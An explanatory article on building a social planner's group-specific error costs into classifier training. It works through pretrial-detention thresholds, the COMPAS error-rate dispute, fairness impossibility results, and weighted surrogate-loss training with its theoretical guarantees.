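# Group-Specific Error Costs in Classifier Training: How a Social Planner's Preferences Enter a Decision Algorithm

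## What does it mean to build a planner's preferences into a classifier?

A classifier is a rule that puts each case into one of two classes, using recorded facts about the case. Banks use classifiers to decide which loan applications to accept, employers use them to screen job applicants, and courts use them to judge which arrested people are safe to release before trial. To train a classifier, a computer compares many candidate rules on past cases with known outcomes and keeps the one with the lowest total penalty. A formula called the loss function assigns a penalty to every combination of decision and outcome, so whoever writes it determines which mistakes the classifier will make often and which rarely.

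In pretrial detention, for example, a judge has to decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. A classifier uses the defendant's age, criminal record and current charge to determine whether to flag the defendant, where a flag means detention. The outcome of interest is a new offence after release. A false positive is a flag on someone who would not have reoffended, who is then jailed needlessly. A false negative is a failure to flag someone who goes on to reoffend, which harms the victim of the new offence.

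Economists leave the question of how bad one kind of error is compared with the other to a social planner, a decision maker who judges outcomes across the whole of society. The planner may be real, such as a legislature or a court administration, or imagined to help think the problem through. Building the planner's preferences into the classifier means assigning a number to the harm from each kind of error, possibly with different numbers for different groups of defendants, and using those numbers to determine whom the classifier flags.

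### What ordinary training assumes

With two possible decisions and two possible outcomes, a loss function has four cells. Ordinary training fills them like this:

| | Would reoffend | Would not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| **Detain** | 0 | 1 (false positive) |
| **Release** | 1 (false negative) | 0 |

When all errors count equally, the total loss is the number of mistakes, and the best classifier makes the fewest. Suppose that 100 past defendants look identical in the data, so the classifier has to treat them all alike, and that 40 of them reoffended. Detaining everyone produces 60 false positives and releasing everyone produces 40 false negatives, so ordinary training yields a classifier that releases them. Now suppose the planner considers a false negative twice as bad as a false positive. Releasing everyone gives a loss of 80, while detaining everyone still gives a loss of 60. The best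 decision changes from release to detention, although the predicted risk is 40% in both cases.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, the computer scientist Charles Elkan (2001) observed that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate, because a fraud costs so much more than an annoyed customer.

The two 1s in the table are already a value judgement. They treat a needless detention as exactly as bad as a preventable offence, for every defendant, and few people who have thought about bail would accept that. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cited estimates that put the cost of a false negative at between 2.6 and more than 15 times that of a false positive. Someone who gives more weight to liberty could put the ratio below one. Commonly used software doesn't take either view into account. Elliott and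 Lieli (2010), in *Predicting Binary Outcomes*, pointed out that logit and probit, two standard statistical models for yes-or-no outcomes, are fitted to match the data as well as possible overall, regardless of the relative value of classifying each kind of case correctly.

A planner who disagrees with the 1s can replace them. Write φ_g for the cost of a false positive when the defendant belongs to group g, and ψ_g for the cost of a false negative. The loss function becomes

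loss = φ_g, if the classifier flags a member of group g who would not reoffend;
loss = ψ_g, if it fails to flag a member of group g who would;
loss = 0 otherwise.

Babii, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this form for the bail problem in *Binary choice with asymmetric loss in a data-rich environment*, a set of slides on the method. A protected group usually means one that the law or the decision maker takes special care to shield from unfavourable treatment, often on grounds of race or sex. In the slides, the term has a narrower meaning. A group is protected if errors about its members carry more weight than errors about other people.

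The table assigns zero loss to decisions it counts as correct, even though jailing a person who would have reoffended takes up a jail bed and months of that person's life. The zeros don't distort the decisions as long as φ_g and ψ_g measure the extra loss from making the wrong decision rather than the right one for the same person, because only those differences affect which decision has the lower expected loss. These losses are easy to misstate. Elkan found that the cost table supplied with a public data set of German loan applicants charged the bank 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same cash after either refusal. He recommended measuring every cell from one fixed baseline.

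### The COMPAS dispute

The costs of errors in risk scores became a public question in 2016, when the American newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS. This commercial tool, made by Northpointe (now part of equivant), scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The investigation covered more than 7,000 people arrested in 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, which used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters matched the scores to later criminal records, counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated every score above 4 as a flag. The flag is the reporters' reading of the score, and a judge may have decided otherwise. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in ProPublica's companion article on methods, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

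| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| All errors, as a share of defendants | 36% | 33% |

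The base rate is the share of a group that reoffends. The false-positive rate is the share flagged among those who did *not* reoffend (805 out of 1,795 for Black defendants), and the false-negative rate is the share left unflagged among those who did. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who reoffended.

ProPublica based its charge on the two error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Among those who did, white defendants were far more likely to have a low score. The company, equivant, rejected the charge. Its *Response to ProPublica* argues that the reporters used statistics that ignore the difference in base rates, and that the scores are equally accurate for both groups. The company preferred to compare positive predictive value, which is only four points higher for Black defendants.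 Other critics of ProPublica turned to calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. Chouldechova confirmed on the same data that COMPAS roughly meets that standard too.

Both sides were describing the same table correctly. They disagreed about which row matters.

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found a processing error that inflated the two-year reoffending rate in the published data set from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and predictive values above are therefore probably too high. Correcting the error barely changes the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

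Could a better tool have satisfied everyone? Chouldechova showed that it could not, by simple counting. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV its positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR its two error rates. Out of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool flags (1 − FNR)pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones, by the definition of predictive value. Dividing the mistaken flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

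FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a redesigned tool had a predictive value of 60% and a false-negative rate of 35% in both groups. With base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, the formula gives false-positive rates of about 45% and 28%. The designer could equalize these rates only by letting the predictive value or the false-negative rate differ between the groups. Chouldechova found a substantial imbalance at a cutoff of 7 as well as at ProPublica's lower cutoff, which some critics had blamed for the imbalance.

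She also worked out how the imbalance affects penalties. Suppose flagged defendants get a longer penalty than unflagged ones. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, the gap in average penalty between Black and white defendants then equals the difference between the two penalties times the difference between the two groups' false-positive rates. If a flag means 100 days in jail and no flag means none, then using ProPublica's figures, Black defendants in this group would spend about 21 more days in jail on average than white defendants.

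A second proof covers scores that have not yet been turned into yes-or-no flags. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated within each group, in the strict sense that 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

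Calibration requires a group's average score to equal its base rate p. If reoffenders have an average score of a and everyone else has an average score of b, then p = pa + (1 − p)b, which rearranges to p(1 − a) = (1 − p)b. When a and b are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless a = 1 and b = 0, which means the tool is never wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved a version for approximate fairness, so relaxing the conditions slightly does not help much. Their result holds for any way of producing scores, including human judgement, and they declined to recommend which condition to give up.

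### Constraints and costs

There are two broad ways to make that choice. One is to impose a fairness constraint. The designer picks a statistic, such as the false-positive rate, requires it to be equal or nearly equal across groups, and looks for the most accurate classifier that meets the requirement. The other is to assign a cost to each error and look for the classifier with the lowest total cost. That classifier may not have equal error rates across groups. A planner who wants them can adjust φ_g and ψ_g until the rates are equal, and Babii and colleagues present this as a merit because the weights make the policy choice visible.

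In ProPublica's counts, the difference in loss between Black and white defendants depends on the cost assigned to each error. If both errors have a cost of 1, the loss per 100 defendants is 36 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, and the tool appears to have no great racial problem. Doubling the cost of a false positive raises the losses to 58 and 47, while doubling only the cost of a false negative raises them to 51 and 52. The tool flags the same people in all three calculations. Part of the dispute over COMPAS was therefore about how bad a needless detention is, although it was argued in terms of error rates. A planner who minimised these losses would also change the flags, detaining people only above a level of risk determined by the costs.

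The idea of fitting a forecast to the cost of its errors is much older than the debate. Granger, in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969, reprinted 2001), objected that forecasting theory assumed a cost that grows with the square of the error and is the same for guesses too high and too low, when costs in business and economics are often lopsided. He suggested adding a constant to the forecast to shift it away from the more costly error. Granger was writing about forecasts of quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes, the early landmark is Manski's *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice* (1975). Horowitz and Lee, in *Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming* (2026), explain that Manski's method can be read as minimising a weighted count of mistakes, with a weight τ on each false positive and 1 − τ on each false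 negative. This is hard to compute because the count jumps as the rule changes instead of sloping gently towards the best answer. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly for every large problem. Horowitz and Lee note that studies using one common exact technique have typically kept to around 1,000 observations.

Computer scientists studied the problem separately, under the name of cost-sensitive learning. Elkan set out its theory compactly in 2001. He observed that standard learning methods try to maximise accuracy, and so in effect flag a case whenever its probability passes one half. He derived the factor by which to multiply the number of negative examples in the training data to move that cutoff to the one the costs imply. But he found that rebalancing the data changed little for the standard methods he examined, so he advised most users to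 train on the data as they were, estimate probabilities, and apply the costs only when making decisions. He also noted that costs can differ from case to case, as the cost of fraud does with the size of the transaction, and that research on this was only beginning.

Elliott and Lieli studied such varying costs within Manski's tradition. In one of their examples, the lender is the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, which values a successful loan more when the borrower is needier. Neediness therefore helps predict repayment and also affects how much the lender values the loan. Elliott and Lieli objected to estimating probabilities first and adding costs later, because a slightly wrong model of the probabilities, fitted without regard to the costs, can lead to very poor decisions. But their own estimator still had to minimize a count of mistakes, which changes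 in jumps.

Babii, Chen and colleagues joined the two lines of work in *Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (first posted in 2020, published in *Quantitative Economics* in 2026). They let the costs vary with a person's group and other characteristics, and turn them into weights on the training examples. They then use the weighted examples to train standard methods such as logistic regression, boosting or neural networks, which run quickly on large data sets.

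## Which decisions do group-specific error costs imply?

Suppose the planner knows a defendant's risk η(x), the true probability that a person with characteristics x reoffends if released. In practice a court has only an estimate, but assuming the risk is known makes it easier to see which decisions the costs imply.

### The cost threshold

Take a defendant in group g with risk η. If the court detains this person, the detention is a false positive with probability 1 − η, so the expected loss is (1 − η)φ_g. If the court releases the person, the expected loss is ηψ_g. Detention is the cheaper decision when

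(1 − η)φ_g < ηψ_g.

Adding ηφ_g to both sides and dividing by φ_g + ψ_g gives the rule: detain when

η > c_g, where c_g = φ_g / (φ_g + ψ_g).

The cost threshold c_g is the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of the two errors. When the risk equals c_g, both decisions have the same expected loss.

The planner can solve the whole problem by making this comparison separately for each person, provided that no decision limits any other. The total loss is a sum over people, so it is smallest when each person gets the decision with the lower loss. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, take the same step for groups. A lender's loss is a sum of one term per group, and each term depends only on that group's threshold, so the lender can minimise each term separately. The formula does not include a group's size, its base rate or the spread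 of risks within it.

With equal costs the threshold is 1/2, the cutoff of ordinary training. Suppose the planner considers needless detentions in group 1 especially bad, and so sets φ_1 = 2 and ψ_1 = 1 for that group while keeping both costs at 1 for group 0. The threshold for group 1 rises to 2/3. Consider one defendant from each group, both with a risk of 0.6. For the defendant in group 0, detention has an expected loss of 0.4 and release 0.6, so the court detains. For the defendant in group 1, detention has an expected loss of 0.8 and release 0.6, so the court releases.

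The threshold for detention depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a false negative is r times as costly as a false positive, the threshold is 1/(1 + r). The estimates that Chouldechova cited put r between 2.6 and more than 15, which implies detaining everyone whose risk is above a threshold somewhere between 28% and about 6%. Even the higher threshold is below the average risk in ProPublica's data, where about 36% of defendants were arrested again within two years, by Barenstein's corrected count. A court that accepted even the ratio of 2.6 would therefore have to detain a defendant about whom it knew only that average, and anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to doubt the ratio.

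A planner can also choose the threshold by assigning a cost to detention. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, count each violent crime prevented as a gain of 1 and each detention as a cost of c, whoever the detainee is. A needless detention then has a cost of c. Releasing someone who goes on to offend has a cost of 1 − c, because the crime happens but the detention does not. The threshold is c / (c + 1 − c), which equals c. A planner who sets c at 0.2 is willing to detain five people who each have a 20% risk of offending to prevent one crime.

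If c is the same for everyone, so is the threshold, but error rates can still differ widely between groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the risk of violent reoffending for defendants in Broward County and applied a single threshold that detained 30% of them. It detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants, and among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, 32% and 14%. A larger share of Black defendants had high estimated risks, partly because they more often had prior arrests. A planner who objects to these gaps can't remove them by insisting on equal costs, because the costs were already equal.

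### When costs vary within a group

The simple formula gives correct decisions a loss of zero. In general each of the four combinations of decision and outcome has its own loss, which may depend on any recorded characteristic, including the group. Write ℓ_FP and ℓ_FN for the losses from the two errors, ℓ_TP for the loss from correctly flagging someone and ℓ_TN for the loss from correctly leaving someone unflagged. The same comparison of expected losses gives

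c(x) = [ℓ_FP(x) − ℓ_TN(x)] / {[ℓ_FP(x) − ℓ_TN(x)] + [ℓ_FN(x) − ℓ_TP(x)]}.

The two square brackets are the extra losses from wrong decisions, and replacing them with φ and ψ gives the earlier formula. Babii and colleagues require both brackets to be positive, so that an error always causes a larger loss than the correct decision. Elkan showed that if needlessly flagging someone causes no more loss than correctly leaving that person alone, while the other bracket stays positive, the best rule flags everybody.

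The formula also shows that the mistake Elkan found in the German loan table makes the bank's accounts wrong but doesn't affect its decisions. The published table charges 1 for refusing a good customer and 5 for lending to a defaulter. The brackets are 1 and 5, so the bank should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 1/6. A consistent table would charge nothing for any refusal and would record a gain of 1 on a good loan and a loss of 5 on a default. Its brackets are also 1 and 5, so the cutoff is the same. Valdrighi and colleagues call this second type of table "selective" and consider it suitable for lending and hiring, where nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have turned out.

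Elkan's credit card example shows how far a threshold can move with a single characteristic, the transaction amount. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent transaction and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the full amount if it approves a fraud, and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate purchase. For a $10 transaction, a needless refusal leaves the bank $20.20 worse off than the correct decision, and a missed fraud leaves it $30 worse off, so it should refuse when the probability of fraud is above 40%. For a $1,000 transaction, these differences are $40 and $1,020, and the threshold falls to just under 4%. When costs differ from record to record, *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) recommends a separate threshold for each record.

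In the bail problem, the likely length of detention and the type of crime can have the same effect. For illustration, suppose a needless detention has a cost of 1 per month in jail. Releasing someone who reoffends has a cost of 2 if the current charge is theft and 6 if it is assault, because the planner expects the new offence to resemble the old one. All four thresholds below apply to members of the same group.

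| Current charge | Two months in jail | Six months in jail |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 50% | 75% |
| Assault | 25% | 50% |

A defendant with a 60% risk goes free only if the charge is theft and the wait for trial is six months. Error costs that also depend on the defendant's group can raise or lower all four thresholds. For example, doubling the false-positive cost for group 1 raises its thresholds to 67% and 86% for theft, and to 40% and 67% for assault.

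### Why valuing a group more can change nothing

A planner who wants to protect a group may decide that its members simply count for more. The natural way to write this down is to multiply every loss in group g by a group welfare weight v_g. The threshold becomes

v_gφ_g / (v_gφ_g + v_gψ_g) = φ_g / (φ_g + ψ_g).

A group's weight cancels when the expected losses of detention and release are compared, because it multiplies both. Suppose a needless detention and a preventable crime each carry a loss of 1, and the planner gives group 1 a weight of 10. For a member of that group with a risk of 0.6, the weight raises the expected loss of detention from 0.4 to 4 and that of release from 0.6 to 6. Detention has the lower expected loss with or without the weight, so the weight gives no reason to lean towards release.

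Elkan noted that multiplying a whole cost table by a positive number only changes the unit in which costs are measured. The total loss is the sum of the groups' losses, and the best rule already makes each of these as small as possible. A planner can therefore multiply all of one group's costs by a positive number, giving that group's loss more or less weight, without changing any decision.

The cancellation requires that the classifier can use group membership, can take any form, and has no quota on flags. A classifier that cannot tell the groups apart must make one decision for a mix of people from both, and the group with the larger weight has more influence on that decision. Something similar happens if the classifier has to be a simple formula that fits neither group exactly.

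Babii and colleagues missed this point in the 2021 version of their paper, which suggests that a planner can eliminate unfair treatment by weighting groups differently in the welfare or loss function. Their example multiplies each group's entire loss by a single weight. Because the classifier in their theory can use group membership and take any form, their own formula for c(x) implies that these weights don't change the best decisions. The same problem affects the simplest example in their 2026 slides, where both errors cost the same within a group, so the threshold is 1/2 in both groups whatever the weights are. A group can therefore be "protected" in the slides' sense without any change in the decisions its members receive.

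The same two sources contain a simple fix for this error. Immediately after the example with a common weight, each gives the loss function with separate costs φ_g and ψ_g, which does move the threshold. In the slides' bail application, Babii and colleagues adjust only φ_1 to change the false-positive rate for Black defendants.

The bail application in the 2021 paper is closer to a common weight. Its costs depend on the length of detention and the type of crime. For Black defendants, whom they treat as the protected group, Babii and colleagues double the cost of each error and the benefit of detaining someone who would have reoffended, but not the cost of jail time in a correct detention. The extra loss from a needless detention therefore exactly doubles, while the extra loss from releasing a reoffender more than doubles. This makes the threshold for Black defendants lower than for otherwise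 identical white defendants. Under these costs, the best rule detains members of the protected group at levels of risk where it would release others, a result that a planner concerned about needless detention is unlikely to want.

So a common weight can change the threshold if it leaves out part of the cost, and the effect depends on which part. There can be good reasons to leave part out, because a needless detention harms the defendant, while a new crime harms a victim who may belong to another group. Suppose both harms are equally bad, and the planner gives a weight of 2 to harm to members of group 1 and a weight of 1 to harm to anyone else. If all the victims of defendants in group 1 also belong to group 1, both costs double and the threshold stays at 1/2. If none of them do, only the false-positive cost doubles and the threshold is 2/3. If half of them do, the false-positive cost is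 2, the average false-negative cost is 1.5, and the threshold is 4/7, or about 57%.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, defend a single threshold for everyone, assuming that the costs and benefits of decisions fall within each community and are about equal for all individuals. Under that assumption, the threshold that is best for society is also best for each group. They acknowledge that the argument can fail when decisions affect other people. For example, a diverse student body may benefit all students, which could justify different standards for different groups. A planner who cares more about one group must therefore determine who bears each harm before expressing that concern in φ_g and ψ_g.

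### When places are limited

Babii and colleagues took the idea of a common weight from Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, where it does change decisions. The difference is that Rambachan and colleagues study a programme with a limited number of places, such as a fixed number of job openings. The planner wants to fill them with people who are likely to have a good outcome, such as being productive at work. Let θ(g, w) be the probability of a good outcome for someone in group g with other characteristics w, let P(g, w) be the share of the population with those characteristics, and let t(g, w) be the probability that the planner admits them. The planner chooses t to maximise

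Σ v_g θ(g, w) t(g, w) P(g, w), subject to Σ t(g, w) P(g, w) ≤ K,

where both sums run over all combinations of g and w, and K is the share of the population for whom there are places.

To solve the problem, the planner multiplies each person's predicted outcome by their group's weight, ranks people by the result, and admits them from the top until the places run out. Suppose v_0 = 1 and v_1 = 1.25, and the last person admitted has a weighted score of 0.5. Members of group 0 then need a predicted outcome of 0.5 to get in, and members of group 1 need 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. An applicant from group 1 with a prediction of 0.42 is admitted, while an applicant from group 0 with a prediction of 0.48 is not. If the weights also depend on other characteristics, such as family income, so do the thresholds. Rambachan and colleagues also conclude that the planner's preferences should change only these thresholds,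 not the predictor.

The weights affect who is admitted here because the quota limits the number of places. In this welfare function, a good outcome adds v_g and a bad outcome adds nothing, so admitting someone never lowers welfare. With places for everyone, the planner would admit the whole population whatever the weights were. With too few places, admitting one person means turning another away, so the planner admits the people with the highest weighted scores. The weighted score of the last person admitted is the cutoff for everyone. The weight multiplies the benefit of admitting a person but not this cutoff, so it doesn't cancel, and the threshold on the unweighted score for group g is the cutoff divided by v_g.

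This also makes the thresholds depend on who else applies. If a hundred stronger candidates join the pool, both thresholds go up. Raising v_1 moves members of group 1 up the list and can raise the threshold for group 0, even though nothing about group 0 has changed. A cost threshold c_g doesn't change in either case, because it depends only on that group's two error costs. The screening problem also has only one number per group, with no separate term for admitting someone who turns out badly. It suits a choice among candidates for a benefit. In the bail problem, a flag harms the person flagged, and the planner has to specify how bad a needless detention is compared with a preventable crime.

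Carrying the common weight over to a jail with a limited number of beds can even backfire. If all defendants have the same costs, a limit on beds just raises the one threshold that applies to everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that every cap on the number of detentions corresponds to some value of their price c. With group weights the outcome is different. Detaining someone with risk η reduces the weighted expected loss by v_g[ηψ_g − (1 − η)φ_g]. If a bed has a price of λ, detention is worthwhile when

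η > (φ_g + λ/v_g) / (φ_g + ψ_g).

Suppose both errors cost 1 and λ is 0.2. The detention threshold is then 60% for group 0, which has a weight of 1, and 55% for group 1, which has a weight of 2. Group 1's greater weight means its members are detained at a lower level of risk, because the weight also doubles the value of preventing their crimes. To spare members of group 1 from needless detention, the planner has to raise φ_1 relative to ψ_1.

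## How are the costs turned into training weights, and what is guaranteed?

Applying the cost threshold requires knowing each person's risk, but a court has only past cases with recorded outcomes and must train a classifier on them. Babii and colleagues incorporate the costs into this training. The planner sets a loss for each of the four combinations of decision and outcome, based on policy preferences or a cost-benefit analysis. An analyst uses these losses to compute a training weight for each past case, trains a standard learner on the weighted cases, and flags everyone with a positive score.

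### From four losses to one weight

Let y be 1 for a person who had the predicted outcome and −1 for a person who did not. The training weight is

ω(y, x) = y·a(x) + b(x), where

a(x) = [ℓ_FN(x) − ℓ_TP(x)] − [ℓ_FP(x) − ℓ_TN(x)],
b(x) = [ℓ_FN(x) − ℓ_TP(x)] + [ℓ_FP(x) − ℓ_TN(x)].

The brackets are the extra losses from a false negative and a false positive, so a is their difference and b is their sum. For a reoffender (y = 1), the weight is b + a, which is twice the extra loss from a false negative. For anyone else, the weight is b − a, which is twice the extra loss from a false positive. With the simple costs φ_g and ψ_g, the weights are 2ψ_g for people with the outcome and 2φ_g for people without it, so each past case counts in proportion to the cost of misclassifying it.

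The formula works because every person contributes at least the loss of the correct decision, whatever the classifier does. A wrong decision adds the extra loss, which is half the weight. The planner's expected loss from a rule f is therefore

R(f) = constant + ½ E[ω(Y, X) · 1{f(X) is wrong}],

where E is an average over the population and the last factor is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The constant is the same for every rule, so the rule with the smallest weighted error count also has the smallest loss.

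This example has six past defendants and uses the costs from the earlier bail case, where φ_1 = 2 and the other three costs are 1. Two candidate rules each make one mistake.

| Person | Group | Reoffended | a | b | Weight ω | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | detain | detain |
| 2 | 0 | no | 0 | 2 | 2 | release | release |
| 3 | 0 | no | 0 | 2 | 2 | release | release |
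| 4 | 1 | yes | −1 | 3 | 2 | detain | release (error) |
| 5 | 1 | no | −1 | 3 | 4 | detain (error) | release |
| 6 | 1 | no | −1 | 3 | 4 | release | release |

Ordinary training does not favor either rule. The weighted error count is 4 for rule A and 2 for rule B, so weighted training selects B. The planner's loss is half the weighted count, or 2 for rule A's needless detention and 1 for rule B's missed reoffender.

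When the losses vary with a person's characteristics, so do the weights. In Elkan's credit card example, a $1,000 fraud has 34 times the training weight of a $10 fraud. The finished classifier uses only x, so it can classify a new transaction, which has no recorded outcome and therefore no weight.

The formula to implement is the one in the 2021 paper's main proposition, because the introduction swaps the labels of the two errors and the simulation description gives b a minus sign, which would make every weight negative. The factor of 2 makes no difference in most learners, since doubling all the weights doesn't change which classifier minimizes the loss. It matters for methods that add a separate penalty for complexity, so the analyst has to tune that penalty with the weights in place.

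### Replacing the error count

Finding the rule with the smallest weighted error count is NP-hard, as it is for Manski's method. A linear rule multiplies each characteristic by a coefficient, adds up the results and flags the person if the total is positive. With 15 variables, such a rule can divide 1,000 people in more than 10^32 ways, too many to try one by one. The error count also changes in jumps as the coefficients vary, so it has no useful slope to guide the search.

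The standard remedy is a surrogate loss. The learner produces a score f(x), which can be any number, and the classifier flags people with positive scores. Let m = y·f(x), which is positive when the score has the right sign. The surrogate replaces the jump at m = 0 with a curve or a bent line.

| Loss | Formula | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | Learners that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error count | 1 if m ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | maximum score |
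| Logistic | log₂(1 + e^(−m)) | 3.07 | 1 | 0.18 | logistic regression, LASSO, XGBoost, neural networks |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 7.39 | 1 | 0.14 | AdaBoost |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 3 | 1 | 0 | support vector machines, neural networks |

Weighted training multiplies each person's surrogate loss L by that person's weight and looks for the score with the lowest average,

(1/n) Σ ω_i L(y_i f(x_i)).

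With a linear score and the logistic loss, this is weighted logistic regression. LASSO adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Boosting adds up many small decision trees, each only slightly better than guessing. A support vector machine uses the hinge loss with a flexible family of curved boundaries, and a neural network passes the characteristics through layers of simple units. In every case, the weights are the only change to the method's usual training objective.

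All three surrogates are convex, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global one. They stay convex after weighting because the weights are positive; a negative weight would turn the curve upside down. Convexity helps only partially with a neural network, because the loss is convex in the score but the score is not a linear function of the network's parameters. Training can therefore still stop short of the minimum.

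### What the trained score means

Suppose a learner had unlimited data and could give every kind of person any score it liked. For a defendant in group g with risk η, the expected weighted logistic loss is proportional to

ηψ_g log(1 + e^(−f)) + (1 − η)φ_g log(1 + e^f).

Setting the slope with respect to f to zero gives e^f = ηψ_g / [(1 − η)φ_g], so the ideal score is

f*(x) = log{ηψ_g / [(1 − η)φ_g]}.

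The score is positive when ηψ_g is larger than (1 − η)φ_g, the same comparison that gave the cost threshold. Its sign therefore matches the planner's best decision, even though training does not minimise the planner's loss directly. The exponential loss gives half this score, and the hinge loss gives 1 to everyone above the threshold and −1 to everyone below it.

The score can also be written as log[η/(1 − η)] + log(ψ_g/φ_g). The first term is the ordinary logistic score, and the costs only add a constant for each group. That constant distorts the probabilities. Software for logistic regression usually converts a score to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)), which now gives

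ηψ_g / [ηψ_g + (1 − η)φ_g].

With φ_1 = 2 and ψ_1 = 1, a defendant in group 1 with a true risk of 0.6 has a score of −0.29 and a reported probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or about 0.43. Release is the right decision under these costs, since the true risk is below the threshold of 2/3. But a judge who read 0.43 as the chance of a new offence would seriously underestimate the risk. Reported probabilities aren't comparable between groups either, since a defendant in group 0 with equal costs and the same true risk would get 0.60.

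In the ideal case, an analyst who knows the costs can recover the true odds of reoffending by multiplying the reported odds by φ_g/ψ_g. The hinge score contains too little information for this. A worse mistake is to train with the weights and then also apply the cost threshold to the reported probability. In the example, a reported probability above 2/3 requires a true risk above 80%, because the costs are counted twice. After weighted training, the cutoff has to stay at a score of zero, or a reported probability of one half.

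### How good the decisions are with limited data

Real learners have limited data and can't produce every possible score. Babii and colleagues bound the resulting damage by comparing the planner's expected loss under the trained rule, R(f), with the lowest loss that any rule could achieve, R*. The difference is the excess loss. It comes only from people for whom the trained rule and the best rule disagree, and each of them adds

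b(x) · |η(x) − c(x)|.

For the group 1 defendant with a risk of 0.6, b is 3 and the distance from the threshold is 1/15, so detaining this person instead of releasing them adds 0.2. A learner can make many wrong decisions close to the threshold without doing much harm.

The theory has three basic assumptions about the problem. Each error must exceed the loss of the correct decision by at least some fixed amount, no loss can be infinitely large, and nobody's risk can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. A further assumption, the margin condition, limits how many people are close to the threshold. For every distance u,

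P(|η(X) − c(X)| ≤ u) ≤ C_m u^α,

where C_m is a constant. If α = 0, the condition allows any number of close calls. If risks spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the threshold is the same for everyone, the share of people within u of it is at most 2u, so α = 1. If nobody is near the threshold, α can be as large as one likes. The costs determine c(x), so a planner who changes them can make the same data easier or harder to learn from. The hard case is a threshold in the range where most defendants' risks lie.

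Write R_L(f) for the expected weighted surrogate loss and R_L* for its lowest possible value. The central theorem is

R(sign f) − R* ≤ C [R_L(f) − R_L*]^k, where k = γ(α + 1)/(γα + 1).

A learner that comes close to the lowest possible surrogate loss also makes decisions close to the planner's best. The constant γ is 1/2 for the logistic and exponential losses and 1 for the hinge. (The 2026 slides swap these values, but the proofs in the 2021 paper support the ones given here.) For the hinge, k is 1 for any α. For the logistic loss, k is 1/2 without a margin condition, 2/3 when α = 1, and close to 1 when α is very large. If we ignore the constant C, a surrogate excess of 0.01 limits the planner's excess loss to 0.01 with the hinge, but only to 0.1 with the logistic loss and no margin condition.

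This advantage doesn't make the hinge the best choice for every learner. For a linear rule with p coefficients and n past cases, the expected excess loss is at most a constant times

(p/n)^[(1 + α)/(2 + α)] + [approximation error]^k.

The first term, which measures how much having too few cases worsens the result, is the same for all three surrogates. With no margin condition, quadrupling the number of cases halves this term. The reduction is about 60% with α = 1 and almost three quarters with a very large α. For LASSO, roughly s·log(2p) replaces p, where s is the number of variables that matter. If 10 out of 1,000 variables matter, that is about 76 instead of 1,000.

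The approximation error is the gap between the lowest surrogate loss that a linear score can reach and the lowest that any score can reach. More data doesn't reduce it. Babii and colleagues stress that their method needs no assumption about the form of the probabilities. The inequality does hold without one, but the size of the approximation error depends on that form. If the true probabilities follow a probit curve, for instance, the ideal logistic score isn't linear, so the approximation error is above zero even when a straight line separates the people to detain from the people to release. The guarantee then doesn't ensure that weighted logistic regression finds the best linear rule, which can affect decisions when the model is too simple for the data.

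For neural networks the approximation error shrinks, because the network grows with the data. The bound for a deep network is

(log⁶n / n)^[(1 + α)β / ((2 + α)β + d)],

where d is the number of characteristics and β measures how smoothly the risk varies with them. With 15 characteristics, β = 2 and α = 1, halving this bound takes about 38 times as much data, if one ignores the logarithm. Halving the first term for a linear rule takes less than three times as much. The flexibility of a network is expensive in data.

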